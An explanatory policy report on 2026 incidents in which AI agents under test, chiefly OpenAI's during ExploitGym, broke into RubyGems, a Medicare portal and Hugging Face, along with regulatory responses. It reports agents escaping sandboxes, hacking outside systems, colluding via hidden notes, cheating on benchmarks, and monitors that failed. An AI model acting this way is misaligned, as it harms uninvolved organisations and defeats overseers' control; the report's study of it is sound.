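# Government regulation of pre-deployment testing for autonomous AI agents

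## What pre-deployment testing of AI agents is and what regulation adds

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an AI model before its developer releases it to the public or, under a broader definition, before the developer's own staff start using it at work. Developers do most of this testing, and government institutes and private evaluators do some, generally by arrangement with the developer. Testers examine what a model can do, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack, and how it tends to behave when nobody corrects it. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model and with what protections.

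The models that companies test before release were usually chatbots a few years ago, but now they are often AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps and use tools such as a browser, a code terminal or an email account. In 2026, agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google left their test environments and entered other organisations' computers, and pre-launch testing went from a rather technical matter to a question for legislators.

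### Agents and chatbots

AI agents had no clear legal definition at the end of 2025, according to one scholar cited in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the policy literature. Singapore's government framework gives a working definition of agentic AI as systems that plan across several steps "using AI agents", but this does not define "agent" itself.

The technical definitions are more useful. NAAIMES is a network of state testing institutes in nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) defines an agent as a system that works autonomously towards a goal, uses tools, makes successive decisions in a loop, and determines for itself how to do the task. The loop is the important part. Given a task, the model chooses a tool, reads what the tool returns and chooses again, until it finishes or runs out of budget. Ordinary software, called the scaffold, handles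 the exchanges between the model and its tools, so the same model can be used for a chatbot in one product and an agent in another.

*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account of agency, which treats it as a matter of degree. They consider how far a system acts without direction, how much it can affect, how complex its goals are and how many kinds of work it can do. If they are right, a law that applies to "agents" has to specify how much agency a system must have to be covered.

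Evaluators test a chatbot by asking it questions and grading the answers. This is not enough for an agent, which can reach a correct result by an unacceptable route, or succeed once and fail the next four times. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes model tests, which check whether an output is correct, from agent tests, which must check whether the system behaved correctly over time.

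*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how state institutes rewrote some chatbot tests for agents because agent tests were scarce. They changed questions of the form "how can I do this" into the instruction "do this for me", and then had to supply the tools for doing it. They scored the agent's whole trajectory, meaning the task, every tool call with the reasoning behind it, and the final output. In some tasks the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to open contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. An agent failed if it obeyed the planted instruction, even in part, or if it refused the innocent request.

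All the tools in that exercise were fakes that imitated an action without performing it. Seah and colleagues accepted some loss of realism to avoid effects on the real world. Their concern was sensible because an agent under test doesn't just produce text, as a chatbot does. It sends requests, writes files and runs programs, and these actions have real consequences if its tools are real. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, across seven models, with internet access. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

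### One evaluation, from the choice of a risk to the release

A cybersecurity evaluation is a good example of these steps because evaluators have worked on such tests for years and publish a lot about them.

Testing begins with a risk. Many developers have a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when a model passes a threshold. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The usual thresholds include help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research. The evaluator turns the general worry into something measurable. For cyberattacks, the question might be whether a model can take over a company's network without human help. NAAIMES advises defining what will be measured in writing before anyone develops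 or runs a test.

A test environment is the set of computers, tools, data and network access an agent gets during a test. For cyber work it is often a "cyber range", a simulated network that imitates real systems. AISI built one with 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. The range is easier than a real target in some respects, because it has no defenders and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. It remains unknown whether the model could beat a well-defended one.

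Testers also choose the agent's tools and safeguards. Developers usually ship a model with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous activity, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. For a cyber evaluation, testers often switch the classifiers off or use a version of the model that refuses less, so that they can measure what the model itself can do. If a filter stops the agent at step three of 32, the tester learns something about the filter but almost nothing about the model. Filters can fail, and a developer may relax them for trusted customers. OpenAI (2026) said it left the production classifiers out of its July test to estimate the models' maximal capability. During that test, its agents reached the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice.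 Switching them off means that the model being tested is more dangerous than any version customers will get, and that testers must rely on containment without the added protection of the filters.

The evaluator then runs the test many times, because an agent's results vary between attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed AISI's range in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 of the 32 steps on average. An evaluator who ran the test only once would probably have reported that the model could not complete the range. Results also depend on how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the agent can use. AISI allowed 100 million per attempt, and performance was still rising at that limit, so the score is better read as a minimum than as a full measure of what the model can do.

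Scoring is partly mechanical, but someone has to read the logs. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old transcripts at the US Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI. On one of the centre's internal cyber benchmarks, at least 4.8 per cent of the logs contained a success that came from cheating, in which the agent crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Other agents had looked up the answers online. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which evaluators call evaluation awareness.

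The remaining decision, whether to release the model, has belonged to the developer. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra is the fullest recent example. Under the company's framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests over the previous few days, it could not rule this out and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. In further testing, Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts direct the model at a hardened browser and operating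 system. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold, but that new safeguards reduced the risk enough to release it. It launched Astra two days later, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026).

The worst grade on the scale delayed Astra's release and changed its terms, but did not stop it. That may well have been the right decision, but OpenAI made it under its own framework. It set the threshold, ran the evaluation and judged its own safeguards sufficient, although it said it would also have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

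### Two meanings of "sandbox"

In engineering, a sandbox is an isolated test environment, typically a container or virtual machine that keeps a program from affecting the rest of the system. An agent under test escapes when it reaches systems outside the boundary its testers intended. OpenAI's July incident was an escape because the test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access. The AISI incident was not, as AISI stresses, because the testers had opened the internet connection on purpose and no agent tried to break into AISI's other systems. A rule written only for escapes would not cover the AISI incident, although both incidents affected people who had no part in the testing.

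Lawyers use "sandbox" to mean a regulatory sandbox, an arrangement for trying out a product under a regulator's supervision, which need not involve technical isolation. The EU's AI Act uses the word in this sense. Its Article 60, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its references, is titled "Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions outside AI regulatory sandboxes". The title refers to trials outside the supervised scheme, but an engineer unfamiliar with the legal term might read it as permission to release agents from technical isolation.

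### Four moments at which a rule could bite

"Before release" covers a long period in a model's development, and a rule can apply to training, internal testing, internal deployment or the release itself.

Models already act as agents during training, when developers have them practise tasks in simulated settings and reward them for success. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to secure the systems it ran on. It held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting one of them on 28 August. None of those runs was about to ship as a product. The agents reached Hugging Face during internal testing, and one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a duty that begins at public release would not have covered it.

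Internal deployment means that a developer makes a model available for use within the company without releasing it to the public. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU's law applies to this stage, which is easy to overlook because it has no customers. Developers use their strongest models internally to automate AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that a company's internal use of a model affects what it later sells and how soon. The paper also warns that the boundary is blurred between "research", which rules tend to exempt, and "deployment", which they tend to cover. For example, an agent that writes a laboratory's code every day could plausibly count as either.

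Public release is the most visible of these moments and the easiest to define. It was also a reasonable time to apply the rule to chatbots, since a chatbot does little harm until somebody uses it.

### What a rule can demand

Developers already test their agents, but careful testing takes time, and a company that takes that time alone may fall behind its rivals. A law could reduce this disadvantage by holding every developer to the same rules. OpenAI said that the controls it imposed after the July incident slowed its research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the incident, told Axios that solving the problem requires rules "enforced uniformly and fairly" (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*).

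At a minimum, a law can require developers to test for a given risk. It can also regulate how they test, including the environment, the state of the safeguards, the number of runs and the logs they keep. Testing methods are hard to regulate because the field is young. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance in January 2026 on setting objectives, running tests and reporting results, but the guidance is voluntary and covers only tests that a computer can score. NAAIMES left agent evaluations out of its own document, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a subject for the network's future work. Because the network had not yet written best practice for testing agents, a law passed in summer 2026 could not have required developers to follow it.

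A law can also settle who checks the work, which may be an external evaluator or an auditor. An evaluation, in the narrow sense, is a set of tasks that someone gives a model, and an external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that runs one. An audit examines the developer too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as rigorous third-party evaluation of a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, and verification of its safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. If an evaluator found that a model could break into a network, an auditor would check whether the developer's own tests had found the same and whether the controls it describes exist.

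The tests of Astra show why it matters who does the testing. OpenAI tempted the model to attack the security systems around a test instead of solving the task. Astra never tried to, whereas an earlier model had tried in 56 per cent of trials. Later that month, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models. Both results can be true because the tests were different, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's result would have formed a more favourable impression of Astra.

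Disclosure is a separate requirement, since a law can make a company publish what it does without telling it what to do. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) sort the useful information about internally deployed models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and they note that disclosure carries its own risks. The most intrusive requirement is that a particular test result block release, which takes a threshold, a test that reliably measures whether a model crosses it, and somebody with the authority to stop the release.

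### Where people disagree

There are four positions in the debate over what the state should require. Supporters of voluntary commitments would let developers write their own safety frameworks and have outside auditors check compliance. Supporters of disclosure laws would require developers to publish how they test and to report serious events, but would leave the choice of tests largely to them. Others want developers to have a duty, enforced by a regulator, to assess and reduce risk throughout a model's life. Still others want independent evaluators to test the most capable models before release, or a public authority to approve them.

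These camps disagree on four questions. Should the rules apply to a model that is still being tested? Which environments and conditions must a test cover? Who should audit the tests, and who should appoint and pay the auditor? If an agent escapes, what must the developer report, and who is liable for the damage?

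## The 2026 incidents in which agents left their test settings

All four camps argue from the same handful of events. OpenAI's agents were responsible for three of them. The most recent of the three, a break-in at Hugging Face, became public in July 2026, but the two earlier ones did not become public until September. OpenAI's agents had been getting into other people's systems for about two months when the company confirmed its part in the Hugging Face attack. In a statement that OpenAI published at the time, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the attack "possibly the first of its kind".

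### RubyGems, May and June

RubyGems is the service where programmers download packages of ready-made code for the Ruby language. On 11 and 12 May, somebody uploaded more than 2,000 junk packages to it. The maintainers stopped new sign-ups on 12 May, removed over 500 malicious packages the next day and reopened registration on 16 May, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*. Security companies that examined the packages at the time could not tell what they were for. The packages were fetching public meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of London councils such as Lambeth and Southwark. Smaller batches followed in late May and on 18 June.

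Four months later, on 11 September, three outside researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, published a report attributing the packages to a swarm of OpenAI agents. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed it as their author. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026) that he was more convinced by the resemblance to another case, also in May, in which OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and used it to pool answers during a timed research task. *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agents behind the June packages sought 49 of the same files as the wiki agents.

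The researchers called their evidence circumstantial, and RubyGems says it cannot tell who wrote the packages. OpenAI largely settled the question the same day in a statement carried by BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). It confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", apparently as part of a training run.

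"Benign" is a fair description of the agents' task, but it understates what they did to complete it. They also ran code on servers that build documentation for Ruby packages, and they tried to steal users' API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to a service. It is not clear whether they got any. The known harm is four days of closed sign-ups and a lot of work for the maintainers. According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible before their report appeared.

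### The Medicare statistics portal, June

In June an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the online statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported these details, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

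The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. Officials also said it wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. OpenAI described this to the agency as creating and reading back one small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or taken credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence "at this stage" that it had seen personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

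The agent had to research public spending, so it presumably had permission to use the web. If so, it crossed the portal's boundary rather than OpenAI's, and "escape" is a slightly loose term for the event. This distinction makes no difference to Services Australia, which runs Medicare.

OpenAI's delay in reporting the incident has caused it more trouble than the damage has. Its security team had the incident on record by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what it called "billions" of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff there found the message the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. OpenAI may not have known about the break-in for the first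 eight weeks, but its failure to report it during the next four is harder to excuse.

Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, Australian time, in a speech at the United Nations. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he had also told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of his disappointment at the slow disclosure, and that the hack had potentially compromised three other government systems. OpenAI apologised within the week and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (*OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, The Queenslander, 2026).

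### Hugging Face, July

The Hugging Face incident is by far the best documented, because OpenAI published two accounts and a technical report on it and let outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that was never meant for release. The prototype was comparable in scale to OpenAI's product model GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part.

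The problems began during training, two months before the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an agent that had to fill in a spreadsheet on 8 May using linked documents, but had no internet access to open them. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. The agent kept trying for a long time and attempted to break into an internal service to get online. Over the following weeks, other agents found ways to leave notes for one another and to reach the internet. The prototype was trained during this period.

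An internal team at OpenAI noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the cyber evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team took the service offline, closed the holes it had found and let the evaluations resume on 7 July. The people in charge of the response did not yet realise that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

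The next day OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the inquiry by staff of METR and Redwood Research.

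Most of the agents involved were stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents looked for help elsewhere, found Hugging Face users' login details already exposed on the internet, and used these along with previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face.

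Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The agents also got into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

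Accounts of the agents' motive differ slightly. OpenAI said in July that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored, because many already suspected that their tasks had no solution. OpenAI found that the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents recognised that they were acting outside permitted limits. One read about the attack, reasoned that it was "clearly unethical" and declined to join. But of the 533 agents active in the group at the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent joined quickly.

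Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that the company shut the agents out on 13 July, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. According to a timeline Willison took from an OpenAI talk, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July but still did not know that the attacking agents were its own.

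OpenAI's first alarm, on 19 July, concerned its own network, where the agents had by then gained administrator access to a research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they had also broken into OpenAI's systems before they reached Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials found in the investigation, and only then worked out the connection. It publicly confirmed its part on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) treats the week in which OpenAI did not know as one of the main findings. A victim without a capable security team might have taken much longer to notice.

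### Anthropic and Google

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the systems of three organisations during evaluations. Somebody had misconfigured the test machines, leaving them connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a model had reached outside systems, or about one run in 23,500. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model.

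The Anthropic incidents are weaker evidence than the Hugging Face case about what the models are inclined to do, because OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier and Anthropic's met none. A model that has been told it is offline might reasonably take a real company's server for part of the exercise. The incidents are stronger evidence about the people who run the tests, because an experienced developer made an ordinary mistake. OpenAI has described similar incidents in cyber evaluations that outside laboratories ran on its models, including one in which a misconfigured environment let the models onto the public internet. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a model hacking external systems during testing.

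Google's case also became public in September. Its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during testing.

### The five incidents side by side

In the table, "unknown" means that none of the accounts named above includes the information. All dates are in 2026, and the Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| | OpenAI and RubyGems | OpenAI and Medicare | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations | Google and three companies |
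|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents were doing | Collecting public information, apparently in a training run | Researching medical spending | A cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards | Evaluations on machines left online by mistake | Tests of Gemini, details unknown |
| Was the model meant for release? | Unknown | Unknown; an internal agent | Main model no, GPT-5.6 Sol yes | One was an unreleased research model | Unknown |
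| What they reached | The package service and documentation servers | Non-public files and an internal server | Production servers, credentials, private code | Outside systems, details unknown | Company systems, details unknown |
| Known harm | Sign-ups closed for four days | Non-public data retrieved; no personal data, as far as is known | Private code and data copied, some of it made public | Unknown | Unknown |
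| Who noticed first | RubyGems | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Anthropic, as far as is known | Unknown |
| Event | 5 May to 18 June | 19 June | 11 to 13 July | Unknown | Unknown |
| Discovery by the developer | Unknown | By 12 August | 19 to 20 July | Unknown | Unknown |
| Notice to the victim | None before 11 September, according to the researchers | 10 September | 20 July | Unknown | Unknown |
| Notice to a government | Unknown | 10 September, since the victim was a government agency | From Hugging Face to law enforcement, date unknown; from OpenAI, unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
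| Publication | Attack 12 May, OpenAI's role 11 September | 24 September | Attack 16 July, OpenAI's role 21 July | End of July | September |

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it. Its main technical change was to expand its use of automated monitors, which flag anything suspicious in the reasoning that models of this kind write out before they act. Before July, OpenAI used these monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the attack. It now requires them for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

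That estimate may well be right about the software. However, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to catch this sort of behaviour while it was investigating the incident, so it had the benefit of hindsight. On 27 June, an alert did go off, but the people who looked into it let the run continue. Better monitors would not have helped much if people had responded the same way.

OpenAI seems to have recognised this, because it also wrote clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default in June, when the run continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it.

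The company is also separating its test environments more strictly from the internet and from each other, so that one compromised program does not give access to everything else. It continuously uses its own models to attack those barriers. In training, it is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising that a task is broken and then asking for clarification or stopping. It is also building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. Other agents are included because, during the incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system but went ahead after another agent sent it the word "GO".

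OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate of attacks can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. A large part of the danger therefore came from the test conditions, not just the model. The result is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but less so for anyone whose servers an agent can reach during an evaluation without those protections.

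### What the record cannot show

Most of what is known about these events comes from the companies whose agents caused them, which searched their own logs and decided what to publish. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, and six weeks later there was a fourth. On 28 July OpenAI said its review had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. That may still be true, but within two months the public had learned of the incidents involving the German wiki, RubyGems and Medicare.

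Outsiders uncovered the wiki and RubyGems cases. They were lucky with RubyGems, because the agents had put OpenAI's initials on their work. An agent that left no such signature would look like any other attacker, or like spam. OpenAI did not tell RubyGems about the attack. Willison thought that either the company still could not find the attack in its own records after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it had found it and chosen not to tell the victim, and he considered both bad. Either explanation is believable, since OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the Medicare break-in and another four to report it.

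These cases also cannot be used to estimate how often agents escape. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 happened on machines that were online by mistake, so they don't indicate how often an agent gets out of a properly closed environment. Companies are also hard to compare, because a developer that reviews its logs and publishes the results looks worse than one that does neither. The absence of other developers from the table is not evidence that their agents stayed in their test environments. The true number of escapes is unknown, but it is certainly more than five, because the table omits the German wiki and Anthropic's fourth case.

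## The case for voluntary commitments with outside audits

The US government responded to these incidents with an agreement instead of a law. On 29 September 2026, five days after the Medicare break-in became public, President Donald Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to control what their models do, check those controls and let outsiders audit them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

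### Why supporters prefer promises to statutes

The administration's main argument is that the United States could lose its lead under binding rules, because they would slow US developers while competitors in China carried on. In June, when Trump signed an earlier executive order on AI security, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) said that government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them" and listed differing state laws among the burdens on the industry. On the day of the accord, the vice president also expressed a preference for working with the companies, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

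This argument has already changed policy. The White House postponed the 21 May ceremony for the June order because of concerns about competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump said that day that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The draft gave the government 90 days to review a new model before release, and the order Trump signed on 2 June reduced that to 30.

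It is hard to know whether a 90-day review would have made any company lose its lead. OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after announcing its pause on the model, with no law requiring it to wait. A 30-day review run alongside the company's own tests might therefore have added very little delay, whereas a 90-day review starting at the same time would have delayed the launch until November. The competitiveness argument is much stronger against a long review than against a short one.

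Supporters also say that testing methods change faster than statutes. OpenAI, for example, had to replace an established benchmark while it was still testing Astra. If a law had named the old benchmark, companies would still be running it, even though its results would no longer be very informative. This is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no statute, because a legislature can require testing and let an agency choose and update the tests. Trump's June order delegates in a similar way by letting the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as advanced enough for review.

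Another argument for voluntary commitments is that developers have the models, the logs and many of the people who know how to test the models. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's cooperation. But in a June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI wrote that the US government has capabilities no private company can replicate, such as access to classified intelligence. It also wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. So at least one signatory of the accord doesn't regard self-policing as permanent.

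### The accord, clause by clause

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which later White House announcements list as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The terms fit on one page, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them as four layers of controls and audits.

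**Internal controls.** Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, "during training and deployment". The risks include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

That last promise is clearly a response to the summer's incidents, and it is broad enough to cover the AISI challenge as well as a true escape. The reference to training extends it to models still under development, apparently including the agents that flooded RubyGems. The accord doesn't specifically mention testing, which is when the Hugging Face attack took place, but the promise about unintended access isn't limited to any one stage.

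A team inside the company should check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. Such a team might have acted on OpenAI's alert in June, but it is only useful if managers listen to it. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

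The accord calls for an independent external "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether a company's controls work. It accepts either, although an audit goes much further than an evaluation. It also doesn't specify who is qualified to do the work or what would make them independent. Desai (2026), in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, points out that a firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter standards, but the accord does leave this possibility open.

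**Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and should ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. This is the accord's best protection against executives who ignore warnings, because auditors can bypass them and report to the board. However, none of the four clauses requires the company to share these reports with a regulator or the public.

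The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The September text had no deadlines, named no auditors and set no penalties. It gave neither the auditors nor the government power to stop a release.

The companies agreed to some of the deadlines later. On 3 December they agreed that by the end of the year they would form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company that hires its auditor on 31 December will probably hold its first board review before the auditor has found anything. The new controls are meant to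 monitor model behaviour in "critical areas", which nobody has yet defined, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

The companies agreed these dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with no budget and no authority from Congress. Trump created it after the signing, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated", but it isn't obvious what they could do about either without legal powers.

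Trump also signed an executive order on 29 September that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and calls on Congress to put the new term into law. This order only concerns terminology and does not give the accord legal backing. The June order deals with testing.

### How voluntary government testing works

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and belongs to the Commerce Department. Its remit has moved towards standards and national security, but under all three names it has tested companies' models by agreement with them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, giving the institute access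 to major new models before and after release. In spring 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-deployment evaluations, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. The centre's officials have since been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second channel, run mainly by the security agencies. It describes a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials, using a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to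 30 days before it goes to any other trusted partner. The developer and the government then choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, will get the model early to strengthen their defences.

This review comes late, when a developer is already planning a release. Its benchmarks measure how well a model can hack, not whether a company can keep the model inside a test environment. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face would probably have scored highly on them, but without a planned release it would never have triggered the 30-day review.

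The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). On 9 September a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There is good reason to keep a test of hacking ability secret, since developers could train their models to pass it, but less reason to keep the public from knowing what the companies have agreed to.

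On paper, a company that declines to take part suffers no penalty, and the order expressly rules out using its framework to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary "in form", and events over the following weeks seemed to support that qualification. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which Sam Altman called "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release in July.

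The Center for American Progress, which assembled this sequence of events, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and it doesn't show that Anthropic lost its models for refusing a test. It even allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, a company that has just seen a rival lose its models will find it hard to refuse a request from the same government.

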